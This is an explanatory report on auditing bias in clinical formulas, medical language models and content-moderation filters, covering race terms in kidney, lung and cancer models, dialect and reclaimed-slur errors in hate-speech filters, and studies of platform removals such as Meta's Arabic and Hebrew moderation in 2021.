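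The new creatinine formula may therefore underestimate Black Americans' kidney function, whereas the old one may have overestimated it. A lower estimate can put a patient on the transplant list earlier, but An and colleagues note that it could also raise doubts about whether the patient can take some beneficial medicines. The combined formula also gives only an estimate, and the survey did not measure kidney function directly, so it can't show which formula was right.

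The results from South Africa are also evidence against a universal multiplier. Among healthy adults in their twenties, Black participants had slightly lower creatinine than White participants, the opposite of the American pattern. A multiplier designed for Black Americans would have widened the gap between the two groups' estimated kidney function. Switching formulas changed the stage of fewer than 5% of these participants.

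Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine seems better than asking about race. In the American data, formulas that included cystatin C improved predictions of death, while the creatinine formula did not. But cystatin C isn't reliable by itself in every group. In Zelnick and colleagues' patients, a formula based on it alone gave results that were 5.6 points too high on average, a larger error than the old multiplier produced.

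### The argument for keeping race in some models

The kidney multiplier made Black patients look healthier, but a race term can also make them look sicker. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* that a race term can be useful when a model's other data are less reliable for one group.

Their example is a model that predicts whether someone will develop colorectal cancer within ten years, so that doctors can offer screening to those at high risk. One of its inputs is whether a close relative has had the disease. Among 77,836 adults, most of them recruited at community health centres in the southern United States, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of White participants reported such a relative. Black participants were also more likely to say they didn't know. Yet 1.5% of Black participants developed the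 cancer, compared with 1.3% of White participants.

A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants and made no difference for Black participants. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, in this case a 26% increase in odds. It underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When the model included race and allowed the weight of family history to differ by race, its estimates matched actual cancer rates better in both groups.

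The change also affected who would be offered screening. If doctors screened the half of participants with the highest estimated risk, Black participants, who were 69.1% of the whole sample, would make up 66.1% of that group under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the one that included race. The model's ability to rank people barely improved, with the AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613. Adding race to the loan model that Coots and colleagues studied likewise improved calibration but hardly changed the ranking.

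Unreported family histories can't explain all of this. Suppose that 8.4% of Black participants had an affected relative but only 5.9% reported it, and that such a history also raised their odds of cancer by 74%. People with unreported histories would be a small part of the group with no reported history, so a reported history would still appear to raise the odds by about 70%. Some of the reported histories may have been wrong, or the groups may have differed in some other way, such as earlier screening. Zink and colleagues adjusted for income, education, insurance and several other factors, and the difference remained.

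Whatever the explanation, the race term improved the predictions. But it was useful only because the model was predicting the right thing, a diagnosis of cancer. In a model trained to predict medical spending, a race term could lower Black patients' scores because their care costs less, and so move them further down the list. Zink and colleagues also say that better records would be preferable to adjusting for bad ones.

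### Lung function and the meaning of normal

A common lung test measures how much air a person can force out in one second. Doctors compare the result with the normal value for healthy people of the same age, sex and height and, until recently, the same race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* found that, among Black adults in an American survey, the average normal value was 3.5 litres using the equation for White people and 3.0 litres using the equation for Black people.

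Suppose a Black patient breathes out 2.6 litres. That is 74% of the value predicted by the White equation and 87% of the value predicted by the Black one. Doctors often treat anything above 80% as normal, so the patient's lungs would count as impaired by the White equation and healthy by the Black one. In the survey, 36.9% of Black adults had impaired lung function by the White equation and 9.3% by the Black one.

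Researchers could check the kidney formulas against a direct measurement, but lung tests already measure the air a patient breathes out, and the dispute is over what result to expect from a healthy person. If Black people's lower average results are harmless, the race-neutral equation that many hospitals now use will label healthy people as ill. If the lower results are partly due to polluted air or poor living conditions, the older race-based equations treated the damage as normal. Comparing how well the equations predict later illness doesn't resolve the dispute, because both types are about equally good at predicting symptoms, hospital stays and deaths.

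The change also has mixed consequences. It could increase disability payments to Black American veterans by more than $1 billion a year and reduce those to White veterans by about $0.5 billion. It could also put some 750,000 more Black adults below the standard for firefighters, although few of them are likely to seek the job. Surgeons may be less willing to remove a Black patient's lung cancer if the new equation makes the remaining lung look too weak, which could prevent dangerous complications for some patients but deny others a cure.

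For children with asthma, a missed diagnosis is probably more dangerous than a false one. Chang, Burkle and colleagues (2025) studied 1,533 children in *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*. Among Black children with asthma or its symptoms, the race-neutral equation identified reduced lung function in two to four times as many as the race-specific equation did. Judging the race-neutral equation fully would also require knowing how many healthy children it flagged.

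Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group that has adopted the race-neutral equation, reports calls for a remedy for people whose disability ratings or workers' compensation may have been too low under the old one. The kidney policy is a partial model for such a remedy, because old lung tests can be recalculated if someone kept the original measurements, but an employer can't easily restore a lost job.

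### Telling a language model who the patient is

In the formulas above, anyone can read the race term and calculate its effect. A language model has no such term, so auditors test it with matched cases, as they do in hiring.

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) first did this with 500 invented emergency cases. They wrote one version of each case with no social details and 23 with an added label such as "Black", "low-income", "unhoused" or "transgender woman". Nine models answered four questions about every version, producing 432,000 answers. The researchers gave higher scores to answers that called for more urgent or intensive care.

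| Question | Models with significant differences | Example, compared with the unlabelled patient |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient need a mental health assessment? | 9 of 9 | Score 73.3% higher for unhoused patients (GPT-4o) |
| Should the patient go home or be admitted? | 7 of 9 | Score 13.6% higher for unhoused patients (Phi-3.5-mini) |
| How much testing is needed? | 4 of 9 | Score 7.4% higher for high-income patients (Qwen-2-72B) |
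| Is the case urgent? | 2 of 9 | Score 2.7% higher for Black patients (Llama-3.1-70B) |

The published version appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that it covered 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million answers. Half of the cases were real, according to Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals*. The models again recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones.

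The main patterns in the published version survived a correction for multiple tests, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The correction mattered because the early version, with nine models, 23 labels and four questions, allowed 828 comparisons with the unlabelled patient, and about 41 of these would be significant by chance at the 5% level.

It is less certain that every difference is bias. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital because the patient has nowhere to recover. It is much harder to find a medical reason to scan a rich patient but not a poor one with the same symptoms, or to recommend a mental health assessment because a patient with chest pain is bisexual. Several models directed Black patients towards more urgent care, so the racial differences weren't simply neglect, but this could still do harm if it led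 to invasive treatment they didn't need.

Comparing patients labelled "Black" with patients given no label mixes the effect of race with the effect of mentioning race at all. If the model treats any mention of race as a sign that race is medically important, "White" could shift its answers as well. Comparing Black patients directly with White ones would isolate the effect of race. The early version also used statistical tests for independent groups, which can miss small effects in matched cases.

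Other tests have found differences that depend on the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examined three Chinese models. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and estimated that women needed less pain medication, while Baichuan was the most likely to omit ethnic minorities from the teaching cases it generated. A patient's education made less difference than sex, ethnicity, income or insurance. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of such studies, found that bias by sex and race was common, though researchers who find no difference may be less likely to publish.

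More recent work has moved to narrower tasks. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Language models handled missing data and unfamiliar kinds of patients better than conventional machine learning did, but the study also examined combinations of sex and race and raised concerns about bias. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) varied both the patient's description and the amount of clinical detail in 100 invented cases. This design can show whether a model relies more on a social label when it has less clinical information.

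The effect sizes in the table come from models available in September 2024, so a hospital would need to rerun the test with its own model and instructions.

These experiments also measure answers to written cases, not the care anyone received. A nurse with the patient in the room may ignore a model's advice about a mental health assessment. Bias could be harder to notice when the model only summarizes a patient's notes, because a reader may not see what the summary leaves out or plays down.

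*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested AI-generated summaries of the care records of 617 older people in a London borough. Rickman made a male and a female version of each record and had two models released in 2024 summarize both. Llama 3's summaries showed no difference between the sexes on any measure. Summaries by Google's Gemma emphasized men's physical and mental health problems more, described those problems more directly, and more often played down women's needs.

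Social workers may use such summaries to decide how much help someone gets at home, so a woman could receive fewer hours of care than a man with the same needs. Rickman compared the wording of the summaries but didn't test whether the differences would change those decisions. A council could test this by giving the two versions to different social workers and comparing the hours of care they recommend.

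## Content moderation: testing filters with posts of known meaning

People can read a post and judge whether it is hateful, so an auditor can test a content filter without records from the platform. The auditor collects posts that people have labelled, submits them to the filter and counts its mistakes for each group.

### From a post to an action

A typical filter gives each post a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of rule-breaking, such as hate or harassment. The best known is Perspective API, from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's owner, Alphabet. It handled 500 million requests a day in 2021 but will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Platforms are turning instead to language models that apply a written rule to each post, as Chance and Chang describe in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026).

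The site that uses the score chooses what action to take, which may be milder than removal, such as an age barrier. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Moderation* that Jigsaw discourages customers from leaving the decision entirely to software.

That choice affects who is harmed by a faulty score. Suppose a filter gives a high score to every comment containing the word "gay". If the site deletes high-scoring comments, it silences people who use the word. If moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those comments appear sooner and the others appear later. The example comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), one of the first studies of bias in such filters.

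### Identity words

Early versions of a filter at Jigsaw gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues, who worked there, traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic. A model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would therefore usually have been right about its training data.

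To measure the bias, the researchers inserted identity words into template sentences such as "I am …" and "I hate all …", which gave them 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. They then compared each word's error rates with the overall rates. For false positives, the measure is

sum over all identity words of | overall false positive rate − false positive rate for that word |.

A filter that treats every word alike scores zero. To reduce the bias, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages to the training data, taken from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected words. The filter got better at separating toxic from harmless template sentences (its AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960), and its performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help.

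Commercial filters still had the fault in 2024, when Hartmann and colleagues tested five services with matched pairs of neutral sentences, replacing the name of a majority group with that of a minority. For most minorities, the change raised the hate score, and "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. But words for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than the word for White people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

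### African American English

A filter can also react to how someone writes. Two studies in 2019 tested this with African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. They ran the classifiers on tweets from people whose language resembled that of mostly Black areas ("Black-aligned") or mostly White areas ("White-aligned"). One classifier marked 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the White-aligned tweets as offensive. Of the 11 comparisons across the five sets, nine showed significantly more flags for the Black-aligned tweets, one showed more for the White-aligned tweets and one showed no difference.

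These tweets had no labels, so the gap could partly reflect what people wrote about. Davidson and colleagues checked this by comparing only tweets that contained the same offensive word. Most of the gaps shrank but did not disappear. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, a follow-up by Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), found that some topics were both strongly associated with the dialect and often labelled abusive, which makes it hard to separate the effects of topic and dialect.

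In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used labelled tweets to calculate error rates. Among tweets that people had not labelled offensive, one classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. Among offensive or hateful tweets, it wrongly marked 7.9% of those in White-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

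The 46.3% figure may be too low. If annotators wrongly labelled some harmless African American English tweets as offensive, the calculation would count the classifier as correct when it repeated their mistake.

### What the annotators knew

Sap and colleagues tested whether the labels contributed to the problem. They asked paid workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, and gave different workers different information about the tweets' authors.

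| What the workers were told | "Yes" answers for African American English tweets |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the author | 42.5% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 33.1% |
| To consider the author's likely race | 30.1% |

The same words therefore got different labels depending on what the annotator knew, and a filter trained on the first set of labels would remove more of these tweets. The experiment doesn't show which labels were right. Some annotators may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of all the annotators were White.

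Both 2019 studies identified the dialect with software that had learned which words were common in tweets from areas with many Black residents. Like the filters, this software relied on vocabulary, so the tweets it selected may have contained unusually many words that trigger the filters.

Sap and colleagues checked this with tweets from people who had stated their own race. Their classifier gave tweets by Black authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by White authors. When software sorted tweets by dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap by stated race better indicates the effect on Black users as a whole, while the gap by dialect better indicates the effect on posts written in the dialect.

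Auditors can avoid inferring dialect by having people rewrite each post in another dialect, but the rewriting can introduce other differences. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that the writing instructions for one widely used set of pairs also called for changes in vocabulary and formality. A filter that scores the two versions differently may be reacting to the formality.

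Hofmann and colleagues used that set of pairs to test several language models, including GPT-4, and found that the models associated the tweets in African American English with negative adjectives, lower-prestige jobs and increased criminality. Differences in formality could explain part of this result. Judging a tweet's author is also a different task from judging whether a post is hateful, so a platform would have to run its own test with its own rules.

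### Commercial filters

Hartmann and colleagues also ran the five services on sets of labelled posts. The table compares the results for long comments, where the hate is mostly explicit, and social media posts, where it is mostly implicit and relies on stereotypes or insinuation instead of slurs.

| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: hateful posts missed |
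|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service missed little explicit hate, but only because it flagged posts so readily, including more than half of the harmless ones. In another test, 200 of the 400 posts about Jewish people were harmless. The service flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of the posts it flagged were harmless. Perspective's good results on explicit hate may overstate its accuracy, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published the comments used in that test.

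Half the posts in these tests were hateful, a much larger share than on most sites. If 100 of every 10,000 posts were hateful and Perspective had the error rates in the explicit columns, it would catch 79 of the hateful posts and flag about 327 harmless ones. About four-fifths of the flagged posts would be harmless, even though the false positive rate is only 3.3%.

The researchers read a sample of the mistakes to find out what caused them. Implicit hate accounted for 19–28% of the missed posts, depending on the service. Counter-speech, which answers or quotes hate in order to oppose it, made up 6–9% of the wrongly flagged posts, and reclaimed slurs made up to 10%. Because these are shares of the errors, they don't show how often a service removes counter-speech, which would require knowing how much of it the service left up. The tests covered only English and ended in August 2024, so the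 services may have changed since.

### Twitch and a comparison of seven systems

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod, a tool that streamers on the live-streaming site Twitch can use to screen their chat. The researchers sent over 107,000 comments to channels that nobody else could see, usually with the hate filters at their strictest setting.

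AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall, but only 6% and 7% of those in two sets of implicit hate. The researchers then replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed. AutoMod blocked all 110, so it evidently relies heavily on slurs.

Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way. The researchers had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The sentences were meant to be hard cases, so these rates don't describe ordinary chat. Across the four main sets of comments, AutoMod blocked about 16% of harmless messages at the strictest setting.

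Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Perspective, on 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the systems agreed more on sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about education, class or personal interests. They also disagreed on statements about Christians. Some systems judged sentences like "All [slur] are great people" mainly by their positive message, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated the slur as harmful even when the message was positive.

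When two systems classify the same sentence differently, at least one must be wrong under any single rule. Comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong, but it does show that the protection a group gets can depend on which system a site uses.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups use slurs once aimed at them as terms of pride or affection. HateCheck, a public set of test posts from 2021, includes "We fought hard for queer rights" as a harmless example. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), four models classified only about 18–40% of such posts correctly, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Their training data probably included plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

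Rebecca Dorn and colleagues asked gender-queer people to label harmless uses of LGBTQ+ slurs and tested five language models on these posts. In some cases, the models were right less than 24% of the time (Cohen, 2024, *Flagged for Being Queer*).

Chance and Chang's November 2026 audit used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the group it targets. They tested four general language models and four moderation systems, with Perspective for comparison. They measured how well the systems agreed with the group members using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero.

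One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, partly because it was designed to judge requests to a chatbot, not posts. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

Adding an exception to a platform's rule may not fix the problem. When Chance and Chang instructed ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, to allow reclaimed language, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model became more lenient towards both without getting better at telling them apart, so it would also miss more real abuse.

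### Languages other than English

Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating hateful posts from harmless ones with similar wording. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the languages with the best and worst results grew as the systems improved.

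Some newer systems cover far more languages, in one case 119. Much of their non-English training data is machine-translated from English, so it may lack insults that have no English equivalent.

The study also found that a filter can seem to treat speakers of a language well while serving them badly. Suppose a filter flags 10% of harmless posts and misses 20% of hateful ones in English, but flags 2% of harmless posts and misses 90% of hateful ones in another language. An auditor who reported only false positives would conclude that the filter was fairer to speakers of the second language, even though it gave them little protection from hateful posts.

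Two of the three authors work for a vendor, Tuteliq, and argue for filters based on what a message does instead of the words it uses. They didn't test such a filter, so their results are evidence that current systems have weaknesses, but not that the proposed filters would fix them.

### Moving the threshold

A platform can flag fewer harmless posts by missing more hateful ones, or the reverse, and the change may affect groups differently. In this example, a filter scores 100 harmless and 100 hateful posts about each of two groups.

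| Score | Harmless, about A | Harmless, about B | Hateful, about A | Hateful, about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 45 | 20 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 70 | 40 |

Harmless posts about A often contain reclaimed slurs, and 20 of them get the highest score. The filter is merely suspicious of words associated with B, so it gives middling scores to many posts about B, whether harmless or hateful. The platform removes everything above its threshold:

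| Threshold | Harmless posts removed (A / B) | Hateful posts left up (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 / 50 | 10 / 5 |
| 0.7 | 20 / 5 | 30 / 60 |

At a threshold of 0.5, group B has more over-removal and group A has more under-removal. At 0.7, both differences reverse. An auditor who tested only one threshold could report bias against either group, depending on the threshold chosen.

The platform could also remove posts above 0.7 and send those that score 0.6 to moderators. If the moderators made no mistakes, each group would get the lower of its two figures for each type of error. But half of the posts about B would wait for review, compared with 15% of those about A.

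The choice of threshold can make a filter perform worse than its scores would allow. On one implicit-hate dataset, Perspective scored a hateful post higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time, yet Hartmann and colleagues found that it missed 75% of the hateful posts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more hate but also flagged more harmless posts. Jigsaw gives customers some guidance on setting the threshold, but most of the other services leave the choice to them.

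An auditor who doesn't know a platform's threshold can compare the filter's scores, but checking each group separately can miss bias. Dixon and colleagues describe a filter that separates toxic from harmless comments equally well within three groups, with an AUC of 0.93 in each. But it gives one group higher scores throughout, so some of that group's harmless comments score higher than other groups' toxic ones. Combining the groups lowers the AUC to 0.79. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents measures that distinguish the ways scores can shift between groups.

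### Who decides the right answer

All these error rates depend on someone's judgment of what each post means. When Hartmann and colleagues read the services' apparent mistakes, they thought 2–13% of the "wrongly flagged" posts really were hateful and 7–12% of the "missed" ones were harmless. They were unsure about many others. Shukla and colleagues counted posts from one dataset as hateful only if every annotator had found them offensive. When they included disputed posts, the share that AutoMod caught fell further.

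The choice of annotators also affects the labels. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Members of the group concerned may understand its language better, but they also disagree with each other. Chance and Chang used the majority view for their main comparison, which treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one.

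Sometimes the words of a message don't show whether it is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could be sent to a 13-year-old by an unknown adult or by an older sibling planning a surprise. The annotators in Chance and Chang's study had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but a filter usually lacks this information. Adding information about the author could introduce another bias. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that four language models sometimes changed whether they classified a post as hateful when the researchers added signs of the speaker's ethnicity.

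Whether a removal is an error also depends on the platform's rule. If a site bans a slur for everyone, a filter that removes reclaimed uses is applying the rule correctly, and any unfairness is in the rule. On Twitch, which allows such uses, the same removal is an error. An auditor should have people label each post under the site's written rule, and separately ask members of the affected groups whether they think the post should stay up. If the two sets of labels differ, correcting the filter won't resolve the disagreement.

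## Content moderation: finding out whose posts a platform removes

Tests with labelled posts show what a filter would do, but a platform's actual removals also depend on its rules, its staff and complaints from users. Outsiders see little of this. Posts are usually removed before researchers can collect them, and researchers seldom know the poster's race, religion or politics. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) say in *(In)visible moderation* that this invisibility makes bias in moderation difficult to assess.

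Groups may also differ in how often they break the rules. Suppose groups A and B each write 10,000 posts. A breaks a rule in 100 of them and B in 400. The platform treats both groups alike, removing 90% of the posts that break a rule and, by mistake, 1% of those that don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 90 of 100 | 360 of 400 |
| Harmless posts removed | 99 of 9,900 | 96 of 9,600 |
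| All removals | 189 (1.9%) | 456 (4.6%) |
| Share of removals that were mistakes | 52% | 21% |

Someone who counted removals would suspect bias against B, while someone who checked a sample of removed posts for mistakes would suspect bias against A. Most published evidence resembles one of these two figures.

To calculate the error rates, a researcher would need a random sample of posts, taken before the platform removed any, and each author's group. People who knew the platform's rules would have to judge whether each post broke them, without being told what the platform did with it. The platform would also have to disclose which posts it left up but showed to fewer people, and whether software, a moderator or a user's complaint led to each decision. No published study of a large platform seems to have had all of this.

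The remedy for a moderation error depends on whether a person or an algorithm made it. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for the mosque in Jerusalem. Its owner, Facebook (now Meta), said its algorithms had confused the mosque with an armed group, the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). BSR, a consultancy that Meta later hired, learned that an outsourced worker had put the hashtag on a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list, an error that a more accurate filter would not have prevented.

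### Asking users what they lost

Researchers without access to a platform's records can survey its users instead. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American adults whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down a post or an account of theirs "for reasons you disagreed with" (*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, 2021).

| Groups compared | Lost a post | Lost an account |
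|---|---|---|
| Transgender / cisgender | 46% / 26% | 19% / 10% |
| Conservative / moderate | 34% / 25% | 21% / 10% |
| Black / White | No significant difference | 16% / 10% |

After adjustment for age, income and other factors, the odds ratio for losing an account was 4.0 for transgender people. But the model had a separate term for being non-binary, with an odds ratio of 0.35, so the estimated odds ratio for someone who was both transgender and non-binary was only about 1.4.

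In a second survey, 207 people from the three groups, some of whom belonged to more than one, described what platforms had removed. Of the 70 conservatives, 14 had lost posts that the researchers judged clearly false, often about COVID-19, compared with two of the 66 transgender participants and three of the 100 Black participants. Fourteen transgender participants had lost posts that were removed as "adult" content but seemed to follow the site's rules. These included information about surgery and, in one case, videos of the participant's cats. Eleven Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice.

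The groups therefore seem to have lost posts for different reasons, but the researchers relied on people's descriptions and couldn't check any of the removals. The researchers also say they are all politically liberal, which could affect which posts they judged false or harmless. They didn't ask how often people posted, and people who post more have more posts that could be removed. Because the question covered only removals that people disagreed with, a group that objects more readily would report more of them.

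Haimson and colleagues recruited extra conservatives partly because early results suggested that conservatives had more posts removed. Deciding whom to add after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely. Participants also attributed about 23% of their removed posts to other users acting as moderators rather than to the platforms.

Users also guess at the cause when a post disappears without a clear explanation, and Mayworm et al. describe these guesses as "folk theories." These theories may be right, but a survey can't show which ones are.

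The survey by Haimson and colleagues found no significant racial gap in lost posts, and it could not show which of the lost accounts had broken a rule. DSA Observatory (2023) therefore overstates the findings when it cites the study among "clear evidence" that over-removal disproportionately affects groups such as Black people.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

A consultant working for the platform can see records that survey researchers can't. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, called for an independent inquiry into whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. Meta (2022) says it commissioned the consultancy BSR in response. BSR interviewed staff and affected people, read individual cases and examined internal data on posts from Israel and Palestine during the fighting of May 2021.

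BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic posts per user than Hebrew ones, and more often left up Hebrew posts that broke its rules. Meta's software also flagged possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic, partly because the company had a filter for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting. It made both kinds of mistake in both languages, leaving up some Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis and removing some harmless Israeli posts.

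Each wrongful removal put a "strike" on the user's account, which remained unless the user appealed successfully. Strikes could reduce how many people saw the user's later posts. But some complaints of suppression arose from a technical fault on 5 and 6 May that stopped people worldwide from resharing posts in Instagram stories.

BSR found unintentional bias but no evidence that Meta intended to harm any group. It partly attributed the bias to Meta's rule against praising "dangerous" organizations. Meta's list draws on US terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. The list includes Hamas, which also governed Gaza, and the rule had no exception for praising Hamas's work as a government. Palestinians were therefore more likely to break the rule when discussing politics, and the penalties were steep.

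The report's main weakness is that it gives no removal or error rates. BSR said the data weren't good enough to publish, and nobody knew how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. Mistakes per user can also differ when error rates are the same. If moderators wrongly remove 5% of harmless posts about armed groups in both languages, but Arabic speakers write twice as many such posts per person, they will have twice as many wrongly removed. The lack of a Hebrew filter is stronger evidence of unequal treatment because it doesn't depend on what people wrote.

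In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch (2022) and other organizations welcomed the report but accused Meta of "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians. BSR's findings support the claim that Meta's actions had unequal effects, but not that they were intended to. According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, and said it would assess six. It declined to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to platforms.

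### Where the 77% figure comes from

The most quoted figure about Arabic moderation is that Facebook flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. It comes from one of the documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, took from the company. ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021) dates the documents to late 2020. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes the mistakes to outsourced reviewers, mostly Moroccans who struggled with other Arabic dialects. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), a shorter version of the story, also attributes them to moderators, but EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) attributes them to algorithms. Because the sources disagree, the figure is weak evidence about software in particular.

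The 77% figure is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that reviewers flagged 77 of every 100 harmless posts they saw, but it could mean that 77 of every 100 posts they flagged were harmless, which is the measure in the last row of the table above. Neither reading means that Facebook removed 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, because reviewers see only the posts that software or users have picked out. The news stories don't report how many posts Facebook checked or how it chose them. Without the same figure for another language, nobody can tell how much worse Arabic speakers fared.

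Other figures in the documents have similar limits. In one case, reviewers wrongly flagged a set of posts in Egyptian dialect 90% of the time. Facebook also concluded that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were wrong, but people probably appeal most often when they have a good case.

The documents also contain evidence that Facebook removed too little. ISD, which reviewed some of them for Politico, concluded that Facebook's software was failing to detect violent hate speech and terrorist content in Arabic. In *Does AI Understand Arabic?*, Elswah (2024) calls this combination of over-removal and under-removal "inconsistent moderation", since users can't predict whether a post will stay up.

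Haimson and colleagues cite an earlier report that Facebook researchers in 2019 tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts and found that Black users would be 50% more likely than White users to lose their accounts. Managers reportedly stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The 50% figure compares how often accounts would be disabled, so it doesn't show how many of them had broken the rules, but the company had the records to find out.

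### Collecting the deleted posts

Users can sometimes still see their own posts after a platform removes them, so researchers can ask for copies. For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) requested copies in May 2021 through one researcher's Facebook account, which had about 10,000 followers. They received 588 responses and could use 448. About 82% of the posts concerned Israel and Palestine, and half of those were about Hamas and other armed or political groups.

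Ten Arabic speakers then judged each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules. They didn't know that the posts came from Facebook or that it had removed them. The researchers mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and discarded the work of anyone who got more than a fifth of these wrong. The judges found no violation in about 60% of their judgments and said the post should stay up in 71%. For 53% of the posts, at least seven of the ten judges found no violation, according to the University of Edinburgh's *deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025). The university also says the judges agreed that the rest broke the rules, but the rest must include posts on which they were split.

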